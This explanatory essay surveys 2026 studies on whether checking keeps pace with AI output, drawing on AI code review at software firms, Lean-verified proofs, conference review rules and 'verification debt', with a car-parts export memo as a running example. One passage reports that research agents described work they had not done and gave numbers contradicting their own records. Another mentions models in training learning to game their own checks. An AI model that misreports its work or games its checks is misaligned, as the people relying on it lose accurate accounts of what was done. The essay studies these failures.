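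When directors disagree about whether the firm should want market share at all, a checker can estimate how much profit each extra point would cost, or show that the target conflicts with something else the client has asked for. But if two well-informed directors still disagree, another model's verdict gives neither a reason to change their mind. A probability such as "60% acceptable" does not help much either, because it could reflect uncertainty about the facts or a prediction that people will disagree. The checker would be more useful if it reported which answer follows from each aim.

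### The claimed gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

AI may also be improving more slowly at work that is hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, as Wei's "verifier's law" would predict.

Their main evidence is a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote. In it, AI agents received the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The agents did all the engineering, but experts who had worked on the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests.

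AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws as the experts, but listed the fatal ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same result, so testing the agents' reviewer would require some good papers as well.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers on scientists' research ideas. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. A checker with access to those records could catch many such failures, even though the research was open-ended.

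Other results suggest that AI agents struggle with some tasks for reasons other than the work being hard to check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently discovered. The agents could measure their progress, yet achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models, even though tests can check much of that code.

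None of these studies shows that the gap is growing, which would require measuring both kinds of task over time. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives a reason to doubt that it is. The author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from "AI safety via debate", and checked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every model before GPT-5 failed when judged only on whether the whole experiment worked. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which the pass-or-fail result did not show.

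The author adds that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for any check to rank them. Some of today's open-ended tasks may look unverifiable for the same reason. But this is only one task, and it has a published answer, unlike a new research question or a dispute about aims.

The forecasting results are also evidence against a general gap, because the bots improved sharply within about a year on questions that had no answer when they made their forecasts. But once the answers were known, developers could learn from them. A gap is more plausible for work that never gets such feedback.

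### What a checker could settle in the car-parts memo

The memo's statements differ in when a checker could settle them, if ever.

| Question | When a checker could settle it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Do the market report and the client's note say what the memo claims? | Today | Open both files |
| Do the memo's figures fall short of the 10% target? | Today | Redo the sums |
| Have long contracts kept similar exporters out? | Partly today | Study those firms' sales and contracts |
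| Will the market reach INR 43,500 crore? | 2031 | Compare the forecast with actual sales |
| Could the firm win 15% of the aftermarket through exports? | 2031 if it tries, otherwise never | Compare the forecast with the firm's own share |
| Is 10% of the market the right target? | Never | The directors have to decide |

If the firm follows the memo's advice to stay out, it will never test the 15% share. A small export trial in one country could provide some evidence within a year or two, for much less than INR 500 crore.

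## Records from software teams that use AI to review AI-written code

Software teams propose changes to their code through pull requests. A developer or an AI agent uploads the changed lines with a short description, and automated tests usually run. Reviewers then read the change, comment on particular lines and ask for revisions. Once someone approves it, the author can merge it into the shared code. If it causes problems later, another pull request can revert it, which restores the old version.

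GitHub and similar platforms record who took each step in writing and reviewing code, and when. Researchers can measure how much a team produced, how much of it other people checked, how long that took and how often somebody had to repair the result. Few firms keep similar records for memos. The records also show what busy people do in practice, although they don't show whether an approval without a comment followed an hour of study or a glance.

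### One company's attempt to double its output

The fullest record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new changes as AI-authored.

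Developers who took up AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate the benefit. He et al. compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues' output rises by 10%. The developer would probably have reached 22 without AI, so AI accounts for a gain of about 18%.

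Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounts for only part of that rise. The study's main estimate is that AI had raised each developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026, though the estimate varies with the statistical method. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

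More people also contributed, so the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The last two columns of the table convert these shares into numbers, starting from 100 changes.

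| Review received | Share before | Share after | Out of 100 changes before | Out of 310 changes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed it (overlaps with the rows above) | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The number of code changes that a person commented on rose by about two-thirds, but output grew much faster, so the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. People did not cut back on careful reviewing, since the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Approvals without comment roughly doubled.

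As volume grew in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's changes came to take 66 hours or more from first draft to merging. This figure fell in early 2026 because fewer changes waited for a careful human review, not because the review process had caught up. For changes on which a person had commented, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

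### What a steady revert rate can mean

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, and individual developers' own share of reverts did not grow after they started using AI. If AI reviewers were letting many more faults through, one might expect reverts to have risen.

A steady revert rate is consistent with successful checking, but it could also hide harm. Suppose 5 in every 100 merged changes are faulty, and the team notices and reverts 2 of them. If AI review works as well as the human review it replaced, the team will keep reverting 2 in 100. But if 10 in 100 are faulty and people notice only a fifth of the faults because they know the code less well, they will still revert 2 in 100, leaving 8 faulty changes in the code instead of 3.

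Engineers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. At April 2026 levels of use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features, which grew 2.1-fold. Some of those fixes may have been for old faults that nobody had had time to repair, but He and colleagues could not tell because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. A better test would be to have experts study a random sample of merged changes, including those that no person had read, and to count outages as well as reverts.

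The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this. It paid for AI tools without usage limits and had many new code repositories, where output rose by 44% after developers adopted AI. In repositories from before 2022, output rose by 12%, which was not statistically significant. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), a study of public projects, did find a difference in follow-up fixes. It looked for later changes that repaired a specific fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged changes from AI agents had received such a repair, compared with 2.3% of those from people. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for the agents, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. The data come from the first half of 2025, so the agents are much older than those at the end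 of the company study. The data also cover only faults that were found and fixed within a month.

### What the makers of AI reviewers report

Several companies have published figures on AI reviewers that they built and use themselves. They are reporting on their own products, but they give details of cost and workflow that outsiders seldom see.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer at the company had grown by 200% in a year, and reviewers were only skimming many changes. Its Code Review system, announced in March 2026, sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel, tries to confirm what they find and ranks the results by severity, but leaves approval to people. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

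The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI review system. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login process of a live service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone. But these percentages don't measure how many bugs got through. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, which is encouraging, although an engineer who ignores a bad comment may not bother to mark it.

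The price of a review is high compared with the cost of writing the code. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers were each using about $856 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, per month by April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request. A review at Anthropic's average price would cost about the same, or $660 to $1,100 a month for a developer with 44 pull requests. This may still be cheap compared with an engineer's time, but it is far more than the small fraction of the production cost that had been hoped for.

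OpenAI's team has explained why its reviewer raises few alarms at the expense of missing some bugs. Trębacz and colleagues weigh each possible warning roughly as follows:

value of a warning = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct warning saves an hour, checking any warning takes 5 minutes, and a false one wastes another 10. A warning with a 50% chance of being right then saves 20 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 8. The break-even point is about 21%. A comment on a trivial matter can waste time even when it is correct.

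The same formula gives a very different answer when errors do more damage. If a bug would waste 100 hours, a warning is worth reading even if it has only a 1 in 400 chance of being right. With INR 500 crore at stake in the car-parts memo, the firm should tolerate many false alarms about overlooked restrictions. A checker tuned for everyday code could raise far too few warnings for that memo. Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the balance between missed errors and false alarms, and they use a more sensitive checker to train models, since false alarms there don't take up anyone's attention.

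As of October 2025, their reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, so throughput was no longer the obstacle. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could exist because the reviewer is slightly worse at judging Codex's work, or because people who delegate the writing are less inclined to act on comments.

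The first explanation deserves attention because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. When the reviewer had less computing power, it also lost accuracy faster on AI-written changes than on human-written ones. But that test included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It leaves out bugs that both generations of reviewer miss, so it cannot measure the shared errors that matter most for leakage. OpenAI's team also watches for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks, as models in training sometimes do.

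The internet company Cloudflare let its AI reviewer approve changes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven agents that specialise in subjects such as security and performance, and a coordinator that discards duplicates and weak findings. The coordinator leans towards approval, so a single warning does not block a change. A critical finding does, unless a person overrides it by commenting "break glass".

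To save money, Cloudflare assigns only two agents to review a change of up to ten lines, unless it touches files that look security-related. That exception matters because a single line can disable a login, as the bug that Anthropic's system caught shows. For advice, length would be an even worse guide to risk, since the whole memo depends on the export-only note, which is one line in a spreadsheet.

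### How many known bugs the reviewers find

None of these accounts includes a miss rate, which can only be measured on bugs that somebody has found by other means. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* ("lights-off" means running without people), Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from the histories of public projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes went in, and the other half were reported afterwards. An AI agent then reviewed each original change without being told that it contained a bug.

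The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Each review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, had managed 47.7%, so newer models may well do better still. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs. The agent found 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the ones they had missed, so a team that used both would have caught 82.1% overall. These results strongly support adding an AI reviewer, but they give less support for removing the human one.

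On 800 further tasks from two large private repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5%. More of those bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines, much as checking the car-parts memo requires the client's files.

Most of the bugs that the agents missed were in files they had opened but misjudged. Across six leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was presented as working as intended in both the author's description and a note in the code. The agents mostly read and searched, and only about 8% of their steps involved running code. A checker that trusts the adviser's account of its own work will repeat the adviser's mistakes, even if a different developer made the checker.

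Yang and colleagues also tried pooling several reviews. One review by GPT-5.6-sol found 57% of the bugs. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 61%, and combining reviews by three different models raised it to 60%. Each combination cost more than three times as much as the single review. Using different models brought no extra benefit here, although two of the three came from OpenAI, and the model that merged the reviews may have dropped findings that only one reviewer made. Asking GPT-5.6-sol for more comprehensive findings worked about as well as either combination, at almost no extra cost.

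The benchmark does not count false alarms, which seem to have been a serious problem in earlier AI reviewers. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined AI-written pull requests in public projects. The projects eventually merged 45.2% of the changes that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. Of 98 abandoned changes that only AI had reviewed, most had received comments largely about minor matters, judging by keywords in the comments.

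We can't conclude from this that the AI reviews caused the changes to fail. Only 281 changes had AI-only reviews, and people may have ignored those changes because nobody wanted them. Chowdhury and colleagues analysed comments only on abandoned changes, so comments on merged changes may have been just as noisy. A low merge rate could also be a good sign if the abandoned changes were bad.

### Whether people still read the code

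If AI reviewers saved people enough work, those who use them should find it easier to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect at a large multinational software company, interviewing 24 developers and surveying 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for reviewing. Most respondents said AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

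Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This is most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so it does not prove that AI reviewing fails to help. But across the company, 56% said that keeping up had become harder since developers began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Any help that AI gave reviewers evidently did not offset the extra code.

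Part of the reason is that AI reviews also create work. Among developers who had encountered AI comments on changes they reviewed, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. More than half of respondents said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Developers also more often met code authors who could not explain their own changes, and one reviewer said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

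The strategy respondents most often rated as helpful was having authors review their own work, with or without AI, before sending it to anyone else. This shifts some of the checking to the people producing the work, which gives them a reason to produce less. A firm could similarly require whoever requests a memo from an AI adviser to read it before it goes to a reviewer. However, the survey measures opinions, and only about 9% of those invited took part.

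AI developers' repositories show a similar strain. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) raise the concern that people may lose their understanding of the AI systems they are building. They compared public repositories from 224 organisations in early 2024, before AI agents were common, with the same organisations' repositories up to June 2026. Regular contributors' code output nearly tripled, with a median rise of 183%.

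People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those changes, and to 36% on changes with signs of AI use. These figures suggest that people were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. That would fit the company study, where the typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month. Review was worst for accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, usually through automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, down from about 50%.

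Human reviewers who leave fewer comments per line are not necessarily paying less attention, since AI-written code may be wordier and AI reviewers may already have pointed out the small mistakes that people used to mention. Other records suggest that human review is recovering. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of public projects, more than half of merged changes from AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes.

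For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both choices are defensible. A firm that reports how many of its AI-written memos "a person has reviewed" should therefore say whether that person also requested them.

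### What code has that most advice lacks

Software teams can let AI do so much of the checking partly because faults in code are often easy to catch and fix. A team can run a change against thousands of tests before anyone depends on it. Faults that slip through often show up quickly. In the study of follow-up fixes, half of the repairs made within 30 days came in the first week. An engineer can often undo a bad change in minutes. One faulty change a day that takes an hour to undo is a nuisance, so a leakage rate of a few per cent may be acceptable.

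The car-parts firm has none of these advantages, since it must wait until 2031 for its results and cannot undo building a factory. The same leakage rate would do far more harm there, and the firm would not see failures regularly enough to estimate the rate.

Some parts of software review do resemble advice. No test can show whether a change solves the right problem, and a poor design may cause trouble only years later, when too much other code depends on it for it to be undone. People still seem to do these parts best. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers did relatively better than AI agents on maintainability, and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability. At the company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they now spent more effort on whether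 a change addressed the right problem.

A firm that uses AI advisers could still copy the record-keeping. It could log who requested each memo, who read it, what the checker flagged, what changed as a result and how the decision turned out. Within a few months, the firm would know how many memos nobody had read, even if the outcomes weren't known for years.

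## Cases from mathematics and scientific research

Mathematics provides the best evidence that checking can keep pace with AI. A formal proof contains everything needed to verify it, so a program can check it far faster than anyone could find it. A formal checker examines every step of an argument, whereas software tests cover only the cases someone thought to write.

### How a formal checker works

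Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from a definition, an axiom or a theorem already proved. Suppose a proof applies the theorem "the square of an even number is even" to the number 6. The kernel requires a proof that 6 is even, such as 6 = 2 × 3, and checks the multiplication. If that step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof, even if mathematicians would consider the step obvious.

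Checking a proof in Lean takes very little time. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator reports that one kernel checks the whole library in about 100 seconds, or roughly 3,000 theorems a second.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof of this version. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the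 intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

The invariant subspace problem, which Claude settled in December 2026, shows how an auditor can guard against this. In ordinary space, a rotation about a vertical axis keeps every point of the axis on the axis, so the axis is an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles much like those of ordinary space. Mathematicians had long asked whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving points) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. The proof constructs an operator that has none. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov 2026) reports that the proof took five pages.

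In the 1980s, mathematicians had already found operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. A Lean proof about Banach spaces could therefore have passed every mechanical check without settling anything new. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which made it false, and confirmed that the proof no longer passed. Three checking programs then accepted the original 3,753-line proof. The result contradicts two preprints from 2023.

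The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation of the construction. In early November, on the third day of a run, an AI system operated by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. For both results, mechanical checking and human understanding came within a short time of each other.

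### Errors in the checker

Formal checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, a researcher published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

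This case shows on a small scale how checkers can share errors and how to reduce them. Getting the false proof past two independently written checkers took two different bugs, but a single bug affected both the kernel and the checker that copied it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the bug. They have since added a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent, meaning it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. They also translated this kernel into another programming language, so that a fault in one language's tools is unlikely to affect both versions.

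Very large proofs still strain these tools. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method for running external checkers does not scale to developments of this size.

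### The cost of translating proofs

Formal checking was rare until recently because people had to translate each proof by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2025, according to Hales, AI could translate a proof of the prime number theorem only if people guided it when it got stuck. A year later, Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. It proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). When Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, experts needed months to verify the 129-page argument.

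Work-years and elapsed days are different measures, and AI systems can run many tasks at once, so these figures don't show the saving in cost. Line counts are also a poor guide, because AI proofs can be wordy. Pruning cut one AI translation of a sphere-packing proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But these differences are far too small to explain the fall in the time required, and translating a proof can now take less time than expert review once did.

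Many AI-written results are still not translated into Lean, even though translation has become cheaper. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, fewer than half of them with Lean code. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was a mistaken sign, and none of the three had Lean code.

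Even when a manuscript comes with Lean code, readers have to check what the code proves. In about 38 of 290 cases, or 13%, Xena found that the code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a narrower result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who trusted every manuscript with Lean code would have accepted dozens of theorems that no program had checked.

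### Matching the formal statement to the words

Checking the statement is easy when its definitions are already in Mathlib, which experts review. For newer subjects, it can take a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that an AI system proved the theorem, since a mistake would probably have made the statement false. This is reasonable evidence, but a proof would not expose a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

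AI can also help check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) describes a public registry for Lean proofs that makes two checks. A program confirms that the code proves exactly the formal statement, and a language model then judges whether that statement matches its description in ordinary English. The second check has the weaknesses of any other AI judge, but the model has to compare only a short statement with its description, however long the proof is. Terence Tao, a mathematician who advises the registry, stresses that both checks fall well short of human peer review.

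A written proof can also differ from its formal version. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, does not follow the written one. They also proved that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that always works, but particular cases may still be solvable. The mismatch doesn't make the formal theorem false, because Lean checks only the formal proof. But someone who wants to reuse an idea from the written argument can't rely on Lean having checked a different one.

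The car-parts memo would need the same kind of matching. A spreadsheet can confirm that INR 3,050 crore is less than INR 4,350 crore, but not that the client meant 10% of sales revenue rather than 10% of parts sold. A checker that reached the same total by another method would confirm the total but not the memo's reasoning. Most of the memo has no formal version, so making formal translation easier would help little in checking it.

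### Correct results that nobody understands

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. It was easy to confirm that the Lean statement matched the hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a reviewed definition. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that every independent checker accepted the proof, but that nobody could yet explain why the argument works. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, did not understand the proof but was more confident in it than in any other.

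*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists new AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them, starting with a human-readable proof about fluids and ending with the Riemann hypothesis. Checking has kept pace for someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, but not for someone who wants to learn from the proof.

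Some problems are valuable mainly for what people learn by solving them. Tao (2026) gives the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so a yes-or-no answer would change little in practice, and an AI solution that people can't learn from could spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give academic credit for original explanations, much as they have for new proofs. A firm wants explanations for a more practical reason. If European carmakers change how they award contracts next year, directors who know the reasons for the memo's negative answer can work out whether it still holds.

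A correct proof is not always new. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 14 were already in earlier papers, according to Novaknown. A formal checker would accept a correct proof whether or not it was new. Finding earlier versions requires a literature search, which AI can do, though it may miss a result stated in different terms.

### How one conference rations attention

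STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI. The two editions before 2027 each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. At three reviews per paper, the committee would need about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and each needs a video in which an author explains it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

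These rules protect the time of expert reviewers. The limit of five stops a few people from flooding the conference, but it can't prevent growth from more people submitting. The video makes authors spend time on each paper, which discourages them from submitting work they have hardly read. It also gives reviewers some evidence that at least one person understands the paper. In Achim's economic model, AI weakens the link between an ambitious paper and a strong researcher, and a good explanation could restore part of that link. The rules are experimental, and the rise in submissions doesn't show whether they work, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

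Lean could check each step of a proof for reviewers, but they would still have to decide whether a theorem is important enough to present. A firm could copy the video rule by asking whoever commissions a memo to explain its main argument to the reviewer in five minutes.

### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

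Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them.

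Both accounts could be accurate, because two groups that search the same databases can find the same thing. Settling the dispute would take several kinds of evidence:

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the DNA sequence in the databases? | Repeat the search |
| What does the system do? | Laboratory experiments |
| Had anyone found it before? | Publications, plus dated records of unpublished work |
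| Did the earlier work influence the search? | Training records and data-access logs |
| How much did people guide the agents? | The full record of instructions |

An AI checker could do the first of these in hours, but it could not find the Copenhagen team's work in the literature because the team had not published it. The logs belong to Anthropic, so an outsider would need access or have to take the company's word. A second model, however capable, would not supply this evidence. Similar problems can arise with business advice, for example if a client suspects that an adviser's "original" strategy came from a competitor's confidential plan.

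### AI as a peer reviewer

Most research outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean, so a language model is the natural candidate for relieving reviewers. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe one system that writes a paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If each paper from the second system had three reviewers who spent four hours each, about five people would have to read around the clock to keep up.

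Their survey of work up to June 2026 finds that AI reviews can be coherent but lenient, and that authors can manipulate them. It also finds that leading models still miss hidden errors and judge novelty unreliably. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, however, AI reviewers noticed many of the fatal flaws but listed them among minor complaints without giving them enough weight. A better model might notice more flaws, but a reviewer that already notices them needs to learn which ones justify rejection. An editor could start by asking the AI for the single strongest reason to reject the paper.

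Some research systems use an AI reviewer while they write. The survey describes one that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. The system also ran new experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the paper may have improved. But the higher score is weak evidence of that, just as a checker's approval is weak evidence that a memo is good if the memo was redrafted until it passed.

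Human and AI reviewers also need records to inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Only 38% reported any method for checking that results were new. The sample is small, and the raters agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the novelty figure is rough. Without an execution record, a reviewer can't tell whether a paper reports a typical run or the best of fifty. Releasing these records would help both kinds of reviewer, and takes far less work than reviewing a paper without them.

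### Whether anyone has measured verification debt

Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for the checking that someone still has to do before relying on a claim. An unchecked idea in a notebook creates no debt until somebody uses it to support a later claim or decision. The debt then grows as more work depends on the idea, even if the idea turns out to be true.

Suppose the car-parts firm ignores the memo's answer and enters Europe anyway. It uses the memo's 15% aftermarket share to set a sales budget, then uses the budget to choose a warehouse size, so both decisions depend on one unchecked forecast. If the forecast later falls to 8%, somebody has to remember that the warehouse's size depended on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map of claims and their evidence, similar to Ma's blueprints, but with "decision gates" where a named person must either complete the outstanding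 checks or accept the risk. Without such a record, they argue, researchers pass unfinished checks on to peer reviewers, who have less time and know less about how the work was done.

Celik and Al-Hashimi's argument is plausible, but their paper is a commentary and presents no measurements. They suggest tracking how many claims are unchecked, how old and how consequential they are, how much depends on them, and how long they take to resolve. They acknowledge that these indicators would measure the debt only indirectly. A simple count could mislead, since a hundred unchecked citations might take an afternoon to clear and one unchecked assumption might take several days.

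Existing records measure parts of the unfinished checking. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The number of Lean files that omit a main theorem is another measure. Neither figure shows how many of the unchecked items are wrong or how much later work relies on them. To find out, researchers could check a random sample, record the hours spent and the errors found, and trace the later work that relied on each error. Formal mathematics would be the easiest place to start, because Lean can list everything a proof depends on. For the invariant subspace result, the auditors traced 55,855 definitions, theorems and other components this way. Most firms would first have to record which decisions relied on which memo.
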